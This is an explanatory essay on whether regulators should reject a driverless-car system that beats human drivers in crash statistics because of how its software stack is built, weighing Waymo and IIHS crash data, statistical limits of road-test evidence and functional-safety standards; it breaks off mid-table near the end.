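# Whether a self-driving system that beats human drivers statistically should be rejected because of its software stack

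## The question and what is needed to follow it

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of a person for all or part of a trip. People deciding whether to allow one on public roads can compare its crash count with that of human drivers over the same distance, or they can examine its software stack. The stack is all the software that drives the car, from the operating system and programming languages to the models for perception, planning and steering, along with the design that connects them. The decision is hard when the crash comparison and the software examination support different conclusions.

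Suppose a company's taxis have driven 200 million miles in five cities with nobody at the wheel. They have had 160 crashes that injured someone, and human drivers covering the same distance on the same streets would have had about 800. An inspector then reads the software and finds that it breaks several norms of functional safety, the engineering discipline of preventing harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. Much of the driving software has no written safety requirements. One neural network makes most of the driving decisions, its developers cannot explain individual decisions, and no independent component can override it. Must the regulator refuse the system?

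The inspector's findings are imaginary, but the crash figures are close to real ones. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark over 271.3 million miles to June 2026. The benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers, adjusted for place and road type. The stack objection is the claim that regulators should refuse a system because of how its makers built the software, whatever its crash record.

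### From sensors to steering

The traditional design divides driving into stages, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. When a pedestrian steps off the curb ahead, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene. Perception software turns the readings into objects with positions and speeds, including a person moving left at walking pace. Prediction software forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds. Planning software chooses a path and a speed, slowing to let the person cross, and control software converts that plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) explains that localization software runs alongside these stages and works out where the car is on its map.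 The cycle then repeats, and the same paper reports that it runs 36 times a second in Tesla's system.

An error in one stage of the software can affect the stages that follow. If perception software misreads a traffic light, to take Kapse's example, the planner can work exactly as designed and still cause a collision.

Some stacks therefore add a check before any command reaches the wheels. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses a reference design in which one channel proposes a path and a second evaluates it. A selector then approves the proposal, rejects it or switches to a fallback that minimizes risk. The second channel is a checker, a small, separately verified component that can block or override the commands of a larger, less trusted one. Checkers matter to the stack objection because they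 offer a way to use software that nobody can fully verify.

DESOSA 2020's *From Vision to Architecture* (2020), a study of the open-source driver-assistance program openpilot, reduces the driving loop to three steps (read the sensors, compute adjustments, apply them), but reports that the program uses over 300 files of Python code. Driving software runs on a processor and an operating system, which divides the processor's time and memory among many programs. These lower layers matter mainly because of timing. At 30 miles an hour a car covers more than four feet in a tenth of a second, so a correct braking command that arrives late can do as much harm as a wrong one. Safety engineers have tended to prefer small operating systems that guarantee when a task will run, and languages such as C that let the programmer control memory and timing. They usually refer to ISO 26262, the functional-safety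 standard for cars, and MISRA C, a set of rules restricting how programmers may use C in safety-related code.

### Driverless and supervised systems

The engineering body SAE sorts driving automation into levels, and two matter most here. A supervised system (Level 2) steers and brakes while a human driver must watch and intervene. Under SAE's chart of levels (2021), "you are driving" such a car even when your feet are off the pedals. A driverless system (Level 4) drives with no human ready to take over, but only within its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and places in which it may drive.

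A software fault has different consequences in a supervised car and a driverless one. In a supervised car, the driver is the backup. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* says the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", and the *Safety* page in the documentation for openpilot, a supervised system, likewise requires an alert driver at all times. An attentive driver can brake if the program freezes, but a driverless car's software stack has to handle its own failures.

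Supervision also changes what a crash record measures. A supervised system's record reflects the performance of both the driver and the software, and a good one may owe much to drivers who caught the software's mistakes. Nebot and Berrio Perez conclude that any serious safety argument for such a system must include driver monitoring and the driver's interventions. The opening case avoids this difficulty because its system is driverless, but many of the stacks that engineers criticize most are supervised. A company that wants to make a supervised product driverless cannot simply use the supervised record as evidence that the driverless version is safe. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the route from supervised to driverless "a false summit", though Waymo competes with the companies taking it.

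### What makes a stack unconventional

Engineers call a stack unconventional on at least four grounds, and one system can qualify on all of them.

The most familiar complaint is about general-purpose languages and operating systems, such as Python and Linux. They speed up development, but they are large, and their ordinary versions do not guarantee that a task finishes on time. But what counts as unconventional is changing. In 2025 Red Hat announced that the certification firm exida had certified its Linux-based operating system for cars to ASIL-B under ISO 26262. ASIL-B is the second-lowest of the standard's four levels for how much rigor a part needs.

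End-to-end models are more controversial today. These are neural networks that turn sensor input into a driving path with few or no hand-written steps in between. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla replaced thousands of lines of rule-based C++ code with a single network when it moved to an end-to-end model in 2024. Waymo warns that pure end-to-end designs risk "black box failures", in which it is hard to understand how the system reached a decision. But Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends also favor its own head start, and that Waymo's experience does not settle the debate.

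The contrast is also less sharp than either side's supporters suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a Waymo research model that maps raw camera data directly to planned paths. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a deployed system in which a learned model generates paths and a separate onboard layer verifies them. So a neural network does much of the driving at both companies, and a good part of the dispute is about what checks its output. Waymo describes its verifying layer as AI-based, so it may not be a checker in the strict sense, which is one small enough for engineers to verify on its own.

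A third ground for rejection is consumer-grade hardware without backup. Tesla's robotaxi relies on cameras alone, while Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that Waymo's hardware costs roughly ten times as much per vehicle. This is strictly a complaint about hardware, but it belongs with the others because the software depends on that hardware. If glare blinds the only kind of sensor, or the only computer overheats, better code cannot make up for the loss.

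The newest question about software stacks concerns code written by AI tools. General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors in 2026 that AI generates nearly 90% of its autonomy team's code, according to Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* (2026). The team is working on a system due in 2028 that will let drivers take their eyes off the road. Code is not defective merely because AI wrote it. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, describe the difficulty as one of review, because in safety-critical car software someone must review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against standards such as MISRA. They built an assistant for this work and compared its output with production code from the car supplier AUMOVIO. The generated C code broke fewer of their pattern-based rules than the engineers'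 code. They warn against taking this as a sign of better code, since it reflects what the automatic checks happen to reward. The same caution applies to accepting or rejecting a stack on its rule violations alone.

### The objection and the reply

An early popular statement of the stack objection was *Self-driving cars* (Handel and Johnson, 2015), a Fortune essay by a think-tank technologist and a lawyer who had been a computer scientist. They argued that nobody can test software merely by using it, and quoted the US Food and Drug Administration on life-critical devices such as pacemakers: "testing alone cannot fully verify that software is complete and correct". A self-driving car, they wrote, runs on something like tens of millions of lines of code, where errors such as a division by zero or a corrupted variable can lie dormant until a rare combination of events triggers them. They concluded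 that someone has to read and analyze the code. They wanted the law to require companies to have review boards like those in medicine, with seats for the public, government and ethicists, but did not ask for a ban on the cars.

Their argument has a gap, because the FDA's sentence is about whether software is complete and correct, while a regulator comparing taxis with human drivers wants to know whether the taxis injure fewer people. Software full of errors might still injure fewer people if the errors seldom affect driving, and flawless code can carry out a bad plan. Reading code has also become a weaker remedy since 2015. NVIDIA's end-to-end driving model Alpamayo has on the order of 10 billion parameters, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, and no reviewer can read those like if-then statements. Code review still suits the parts around such a model, including any checker.

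The plain reply to Handel and Johnson is that crashes, not code, hurt people. They wrote before any driverless taxi service existed, but there is now a large record to weigh against the inspector's worries. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* pairs an opposing argument with an op-ed by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, who compares the situation to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. Zipper (2026), a skeptic, points out that such arguments imply that rules that slow the cars' rollout are, in effect, killing people.

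The reply is right that a safety regulator should ultimately care about injuries. But it depends on two assumptions, that past crashes are a good guide to future ones and that a low crash rate is all a company owes to the people around its cars. Critics of unconventional stacks reject one of them, often without making clear which.

### Three readings of the objection

On the risk reading, a poor stack is evidence of danger that the crash record has not measured. Salako and Muhammad show one way a record can mislead. They consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned path or intervenes. It can fail by braking for nothing or by missing a real hazard. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind. An assessor who knew only the total of four failures would have to guess how many were of each kind, and Salako and Muhammad find that even guesses meant to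 be cautious can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their result concerns one component's decisions and does not directly apply to a fleet's crash total, but such a total leaves out even more detail. Because the risk reading is a claim about probability, it should weaken as the system accumulates good miles, unless ordinary driving would rarely trigger the feared fault.

On the duty reading, a company owes other road users a certain level of care in how it builds the system, whatever the risk turns out to be. Engineering standards partly work this way. Salako and Muhammad note that ISO 26262 requires developers to produce evidence about the software components themselves, including written safety requirements and tests of individual units. Zinovyeva and colleagues make the same point about single functions: the code must work, and an engineer must also be able to attribute it to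 a specific requirement. A restaurant that has never made anyone ill can fail a hygiene inspection for similar reasons. But such rules may have no worth apart from the harm they prevent. If they are only a stand-in for safety, a direct measurement of safety should outrank them. ISO 26262 itself gives some weight to experience, since it lets developers argue that an existing component has proved itself in use.

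The repair reading is about whether a maker can find and fix the cause of the next crash, however good the system's record is so far. Kapse argues that engineers can trace a malfunction in a modular stack to the module responsible, and that an end-to-end model makes the source of an error hard to find. A maker who cannot find a cause will struggle to show that a fix has removed it, or to tell an injured person what happened. This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Kapse's paper is a narrative review that does not measure how long repairs take, and it also says that the connections between modules are hard to maintain. Waymo goes further and calls its industry's early many-module designs "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. Developers of end-to-end models do correct bad behavior, by collecting examples of it and retraining. The main disagreement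 here is probably over whether that counts as repair when nobody can say what was wrong inside the network.

If the regulator knew for certain that the current version of the software, on its current roads, would keep injuring people at a fifth of the human rate, the risk reading would give no reason to refuse it. The duty reading would keep its full force, but the repair reading would keep only some, because companies replace their software often and even a very safe system will have some crashes that someone must explain.

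### Possible responses

After a bad inspection report, a regulator can accept the system on conditions instead of refusing it. It might require an independent checker like the one in NVIDIA's design, which runs an end-to-end model beside a rule-based stack and switches to the rule-based stack when confidence drops. Or it might require the company to grow its fleet in stages, so that few people are exposed while evidence from safe operation builds up. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work that ties each stage to a conservative statistical estimate. Conditions about logging and investigation would address the repair reading more directly than either of these.

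A regulator can also narrow the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the cars may drive. In Austin, Waymo began with a bounded service area and widened it as it confirmed with data how the cars performed in local traffic. Narrowing the domain works well against faults that depend on place, speed or weather, but it does little against a corrupted variable, which can cause a failure on any street.

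Accepting the system outright means treating the crash record as sufficient and the inspector's findings as the company's own affair. The harm from refusing it outright depends on who drives instead. In the opening case, human drivers would have about four injury crashes per million miles and the taxis have 0.8, so if people drive those trips themselves, there will be roughly three more injury crashes per million miles. Someone who refuses on the duty reading has to accept those additional crashes, while someone who refuses on the risk reading disputes that estimate because the 0.8 may not last.

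## What crash records show about driverless cars and human drivers

To compare a driverless fleet with human drivers, a researcher needs to know how many crashes the fleet had and how many miles it drove. US regulators require companies to report the crashes but not the miles. Only Waymo regularly publishes its driverless mileage, so nearly all the evidence comes from that one fleet.

Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (September 2026) reports Waymo's latest figures, which run to the end of June 2026. They cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller shares in Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than expected from its benchmark for human drivers, a difference of 55 crashes. It also reports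 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle (357 fewer) and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury (841 fewer). Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark, those involving cyclists 86% and those involving motorcyclists 82%. All these counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

The percentages depend as much on the human benchmark as on how the taxis performed, and that benchmark is an estimate because nobody can observe how people would have driven the same trips.

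### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. For most of the period, companies had to report almost any contact. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mile an hour. People seldom call the police about such minor collisions, so Waymo's main comparisons use injuries and airbag deployments, which both sets of records capture fairly well.

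The crash rate for human drivers comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two private cars is recorded as one crash but involves two human drivers. When a Waymo hits a private car, only one vehicle from Waymo's fleet has crashed, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile. By Waymo's account, US drivers in 2022 had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure would make Waymo's taxis look almost twice as bad compared with human drivers.

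Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where in a city its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each. Their city average is 4. A taxi fleet that does 90% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 5.6, which is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2. Waymo does this calculation with small map cells covering each city.

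Waymo also raises the human benchmark for any reported injury, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. The adjusted benchmark is 3.77 per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly less favorable to its cars.

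### What three serious crashes can show

The 95% figure comes from very few crashes. If 55 fewer crashes is a reduction of 94.8%, human drivers would have had about 58, and Waymo's cars had 3. The city rates give the same total, with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in the other three cities. Outsiders can recount the crashes from files Waymo offers for download, which include the miles driven in each city and a list of crashes with their federal report numbers and the outcome groups Waymo assigned them to (Waymo, 2025).

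A count of three crashes could easily have been one or six by chance. Statisticians usually allow for this with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often events occur when they happen independently at a steady average rate. If the true average for this many miles is λ, the probability of exactly k crashes is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. The 95% interval runs from the λ at which three or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time to the λ at which three or fewer would, which is about 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing by the 58 crashes expected of human drivers gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, or a reduction of 85% to 99%.

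Even the bottom of that range would be a very large improvement. But the interval accounts only for chance variation in the count, and the count may be incomplete. Waymo classes a crash as serious when the police report describes someone as killed or incapacitated, and it marks the crash as "unknown" until it has the report. If late reports added two serious crashes, the count would rise to five and the reduction would fall to 91%.

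Waymo's reported reduction in serious-injury crashes has been rising. An earlier update gave 92% at 170 million miles, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave 94% at 220 million. A count that stayed at three while the miles accumulated would produce the same rise, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the driving improved. The June update's 47 fewer crashes at 94% implies 50 expected and 3 observed, the same 3 as in the later figures. If the count stayed at three from 170 million miles onward, the fleet drove about 100 million miles without another serious crash, a distance over which human drivers would have had more than 20.

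The injury figure is based on many more crashes. A reduction of 841 crashes, or 82%, implies about 183 crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,024. The same Poisson method gives a range of roughly 79% to 85%, so chance is not the main source of doubt about this figure.

The mix of injury crashes also differs from that of human drivers. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 predicted by the benchmark. Even a car that drives perfectly can be hit from behind, and the improvement in front-to-rear collisions was much smaller, with 88 injury crashes against a predicted 169. These collisions account for almost half of the injury crashes that remain.

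### The insurers' test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, has made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the reporting problem by removing the robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than raising the human count to include unreported crashes.

The three researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents after they removed duplicates. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off. They also excluded those that were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car, leaving 736. They then read the company's written account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive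 sensors and no well-known company's name. They always counted airbag deployments, and usually did not count incidents in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

Only 159 incidents, or 22%, passed this test, even though the researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those cars drove about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

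The method depends on judgment, which Teoh and colleagues say is perhaps its chief limitation. They checked their coding against notes of police involvement in the federal data, which appeared in 68% of the cases coded as reportable, 42% of those coded as possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. These shares fall in the expected order and suggest that, if anything, the team counted too many Waymo crashes. They also call the method "unsustainable" because nobody can keep reading every narrative as fleets grow.

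The study is not wholly independent of Waymo either. Waymo supplied the mileage, and the companies wrote the crash narratives and sometimes blacked out parts of them. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a published checklist for doing such comparisons well. None of this suggests bias, and false crash reports would expose a company to federal enforcement. Still, both studies use the same mileage, so a skeptic who distrusts it has reason to doubt both.

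The results vary more between cities than the overall figure suggests. The table shows them beside Waymo's own figures for reductions in injury crashes, which cover a later and much longer period.

| City | Driverless miles in the IIHS study | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference | Waymo's own figure for injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
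| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 84% lower |

Austin's apparently poor crash rate is almost no evidence about safety, because it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. A count of two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also notes that the Austin sample was small. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there.

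In San Francisco, luck does not explain the gap between 35% and 90%. Part of the gap arises because one figure covers all police-reportable crashes and the other covers only injury crashes. The human benchmarks also differ. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Geography presumably explains much of the rest, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places across the bay, while Waymo weighted its benchmark toward the dense streets where its taxis work.

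Waymo's approach seems better for this purpose, since a taxi on a crowded downtown street should be compared with human drivers on that street. But it makes the result depend on a statistical model. Using the much lower IIHS figure of 1.27 for human drivers shrinks Waymo's advantage, but its San Francisco injury crash rate of 0.67 is still 47% lower. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because the 0.67 includes injuries that nobody reported to the police and the 1.27 includes quieter suburbs.

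### Peer review and insurance claims

Waymo's method has also passed peer review. Kusano and colleagues, writing for Waymo in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, broken down by type of crash. Waymo uses the same methods for its current figures. Reviewers judged the method sound and the conclusions justified, but peer review does not mean that anyone recounted the crashes. Teoh and colleagues call the correction for unreported crashes reasonable but point out that it assumes those crashes resemble the minor ones that driverless companies must report. Their own method avoids this assumption, and the two approaches still give similar results for injury crashes, at 81% and 82% fewer.

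The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims for Waymo's driverless cars with those for human drivers. Liability claims are demands for payment from people who say the insured car harmed them or their property. They don't depend on whether anyone called the police. They are also better evidence of responsibility than crash counts, because people have less reason to claim against a driver they ran into. The first study, over 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. The second, over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims.

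The second study also compared Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's fleet is new, so some of its advantage over older private cars could come from automatic braking and other safety features rather than from its driving software. Against the newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so vehicle age explains very little of the difference. Swiss Re is more impartial than Waymo, but Waymo employees co-wrote both studies.

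### What the benchmark leaves out

The average human driver is a low standard in one respect, because human crash rates include crashes by people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than this does not make a driverless car "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, and Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its internal testing. But nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate per mile. For a regulator deciding whether driverless taxis should replace ordinary traffic, the average is probably the right comparison, since the taxis would replace average drivers.

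Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, because a taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. Empty cars can't explain most of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82%. Whether to treat empty cars as a bias or a benefit is partly a matter of taste. Having fewer people at risk benefits the city, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cancel the gain.

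Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If one of its taxis stops abruptly and the two cars behind it swerve into each other, the crash doesn't count. Waymo does this to match the data on human drivers, because police databases don't list untouched vehicles either. But software might cause such crashes more often than people do, by behaving in ways other drivers don't expect. The federal reports can include these crashes if the company's car allegedly contributed to them, but the police databases have no human rate to compare them with.

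All of the records come from Waymo's operating domain, mapped parts of five warm cities with no appreciable snow. The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare, and freeway driving exposes software to higher speeds and different hazards. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. This may make Waymo look worse by comparison. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. That would fit Waymo's cars doing more of their driving at night, but nobody has published the mileage that would confirm it.

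Remote assistance matters more to the objection to the software stack than to the safety comparison, since a passenger has no reason to care who or what prevented a crash. When a Waymo car can't interpret a situation, it can request information from a person in an operations center. Waymo says that an independent audit found its program in line with industry practice and that the cars still count as autonomous. The assistance is relevant to an inspector who has found faults in the software, because the crash record reflects the whole service, including the people who help the cars and the staff who maintain them. The federal data do not distinguish between advising a car and steering it from a distance.

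The crash record is also of limited use for judging software, because the software did not cause most of the crashes. Teoh and colleagues thought a Waymo car was the main contributor in only 5 of the 64 driverless crashes, and possibly in 5 more. This reflects very well on the cars' driving, but it also means that 50 million miles produced only about ten crashes from which an investigator could learn how the software fails.

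### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes and says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports for any driverless operator from July 2021 to the end of 2024. Human drivers in their data were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, only about one would be expected in Waymo's 50 million miles, so a count of zero is weak evidence.

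At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo counts deaths in its category of serious injuries or worse, so at most three of the crashes in its comparison were fatal. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes when six were expected, but only a 0.25% chance of none. Without the exact number of fatal crashes, the record isn't enough to establish that driverless cars kill fewer people, though the figures for serious injuries make it likely.

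Waymo's researchers have used simulation to try to fill the gap. They reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence that the software doesn't repeat typical human mistakes, such as speeding. But the simulations don't measure deaths that software might cause in situations where people rarely crash, which are the situations that worry an inspector.

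### Why supervised miles do not count

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and openpilot have also covered very long distances, and their supporters often cite those miles. But both systems are supervised by a human driver, so their records reflect the driver and the software together and provide little evidence about the software alone.

Two supervised systems could each have one crash per million miles even if one made 100 times as many dangerous mistakes as the other. The first might make 10 per million miles, of which its drivers catch nine, while the second makes 1,000, of which its drivers catch 999. If the companies removed the drivers, the first system would have 10 crashes per million miles and the second would have 1,000.

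To separate the system's contribution to safety from the driver's, a researcher would need to know how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't. Counting interventions isn't enough, because people take over for many reasons, including impatience and nerves. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they use it mostly on easy roads and turn it off in heavy rain, its crash rate can't be fairly compared with that of ordinary driving.

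The IIHS data contain a hint that human supervisors prevent crashes the software would otherwise cause. Among police-reportable crashes of automated cars with a supervisor on board and no remote operator, the automated car struck something in 1 of 41, compared with 11 of 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. These numbers are small, and the supervised cars came from several companies. Teoh and colleagues calculated their crash rate from driverless operation alone, leaving out the miles Waymo's cars drove under supervision and the 25 police-reportable crashes they had during those miles.

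Supervision can also make the software look less safe than it is. IIHS warns that the monotony of watching a car drive itself wears down attention and that many drivers trust these systems too much. A driver who grabs the wheel in a panic may cause a crash the software would have avoided. So a supervised crash record can't prove either that the software is bad or that it beats human drivers.

### Which operators qualify

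As of IIHS's July 2026 release, Waymo was the only operator with a published record showing that its driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. Other companies' cars may well be safer than human drivers too. Those companies must report their crashes, but the reports can't be turned into crash rates without mileage. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data to Waymo's 89, which could mean that Zoox drives well or only that it drove very little. The lack of driverless mileage also prevents a judgment on any driverless service Tesla runs, however many supervised miles its customers have driven.

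Waymo, the one company that has shown a better crash record than human drivers, uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, and has a separate layer that checks the paths its driving model proposes. Engineers who object to camera-only cars or to end-to-end models without an independent check are therefore mostly objecting to other companies' stacks. Waymo's record is good evidence that a driverless car can be much safer than the average driver, but it doesn't show how safe another company's cars are if they use a different stack.

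## How much a good record can prove

A regulator reads a crash record to judge how safe the cars will be on miles they have not yet driven. Statisticians have a simple way to estimate this risk when the harm in question has never happened.

Suppose a car causes that harm with probability p on each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving n miles without the harm is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. A car with rate p would therefore have only a 5% chance of driving about 3/p miles without the harm, so a clean record of that length gives 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than p.

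In 2016 *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. That would have taken a hundred test cars twelve and a half years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's fleet then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. The report concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release.

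A taxi fleet that covers 4 million miles a week can now drive 275 million in about 16 months. But 275 million is a minimum, because it is enough only if nobody dies, and it would show only that the cars are as safe as human drivers. If the cars were 20% safer and some deaths occurred, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing the improvement, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. The human death rate, which was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, also changes, and each further improvement in ordinary cars raises the number of miles a driverless fleet needs.

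The requirement is much lower for common harms. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the same rule gives 3.9 million miles.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Software engineers had run into this limit more than twenty years earlier, as computers took over aircraft controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets that standard fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of over a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

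One possible alternative was to measure how a program improved as programmers fixed it, and then extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing and fixing software improves its reliability more and more slowly. Programmers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults cause failures less often, so they are harder to find. In one military command system, the total running time at the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. At the 130th failure, it was 70 times the estimated mean time, which had itself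 grown longer. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

A fleet encounters such faults more often than a single car does. Covering 4 million miles a week at 25 miles an hour takes about 950 cars running around the clock, and together they would encounter each 5,000-year fault roughly once every five years. If the software contained a hundred such faults, the fleet would have about 19 failures a year, though many might be harmless. Unlike reading the code, a clean record puts an upper limit on the combined rate of all these faults, including those no inspector has found.

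Driving is also an easier case than flying. At 25 miles an hour, the human fatality rate is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, nearly 3,000 times the failure rate in Butler and Finelli's example. Littlewood and Strigini allowed that where a computer takes over a task people often get wrong (they had robotic surgery in mind), a moderately dependable machine would often reduce the risk. That is roughly the argument for robotaxis, and it works for ordinary crashes because they happen often enough to measure.

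### Counting the stack as evidence

The rule of three doesn't factor in anything known before the first mile, so the requirement is 275 million miles whether the car has a carefully verified checker or a hastily written control program. An assessor who has examined both would reasonably want less evidence from the first car.

Bayesian statistics allows for this. The assessor starts with a probability distribution over the possible crash rates and updates it as the miles come in. But few assessors could honestly specify the whole starting distribution. Many analysts instead choose a mathematically convenient curve, which adds unjustified assumptions. When the harm is very rare, there are too little data to correct them.

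*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor gives only an engineering goal ε, which is the rate the developers were aiming for, and a prior confidence θ that they achieved it. The method then uses the prior distribution least favorable to the car among all those that fit ε and θ.

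When nobody has died, the least favorable case is easy to describe. With probability θ the car only just meets its goal, so its fatality rate is exactly ε. With probability 1 − θ it is very slightly worse than p, the rate the regulator wants to rule out. A car that only just fails is the hardest kind to expose, since it has the best chance of producing a clean record. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is acceptable are

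θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human fatality rate and ε at a hundredth of it. An assessor then needs 69 million miles without a death if their prior confidence is 90%, about 273 million if it is 50%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

We can therefore be as confident in the distrusted stack as in the trusted one once it has driven about 407 million more miles, which would take two years for a fleet that covers 4 million miles a week. That extra distance is a fair measure of how much evidence a good stack provides about deaths. The table gives the lowest confidence that the formula supports, at each stage, for the claim that the car kills no more often than human drivers.

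| Miles without a death | Starting from 90% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 100 million | 96.4% | 74.6% | 24.6% |
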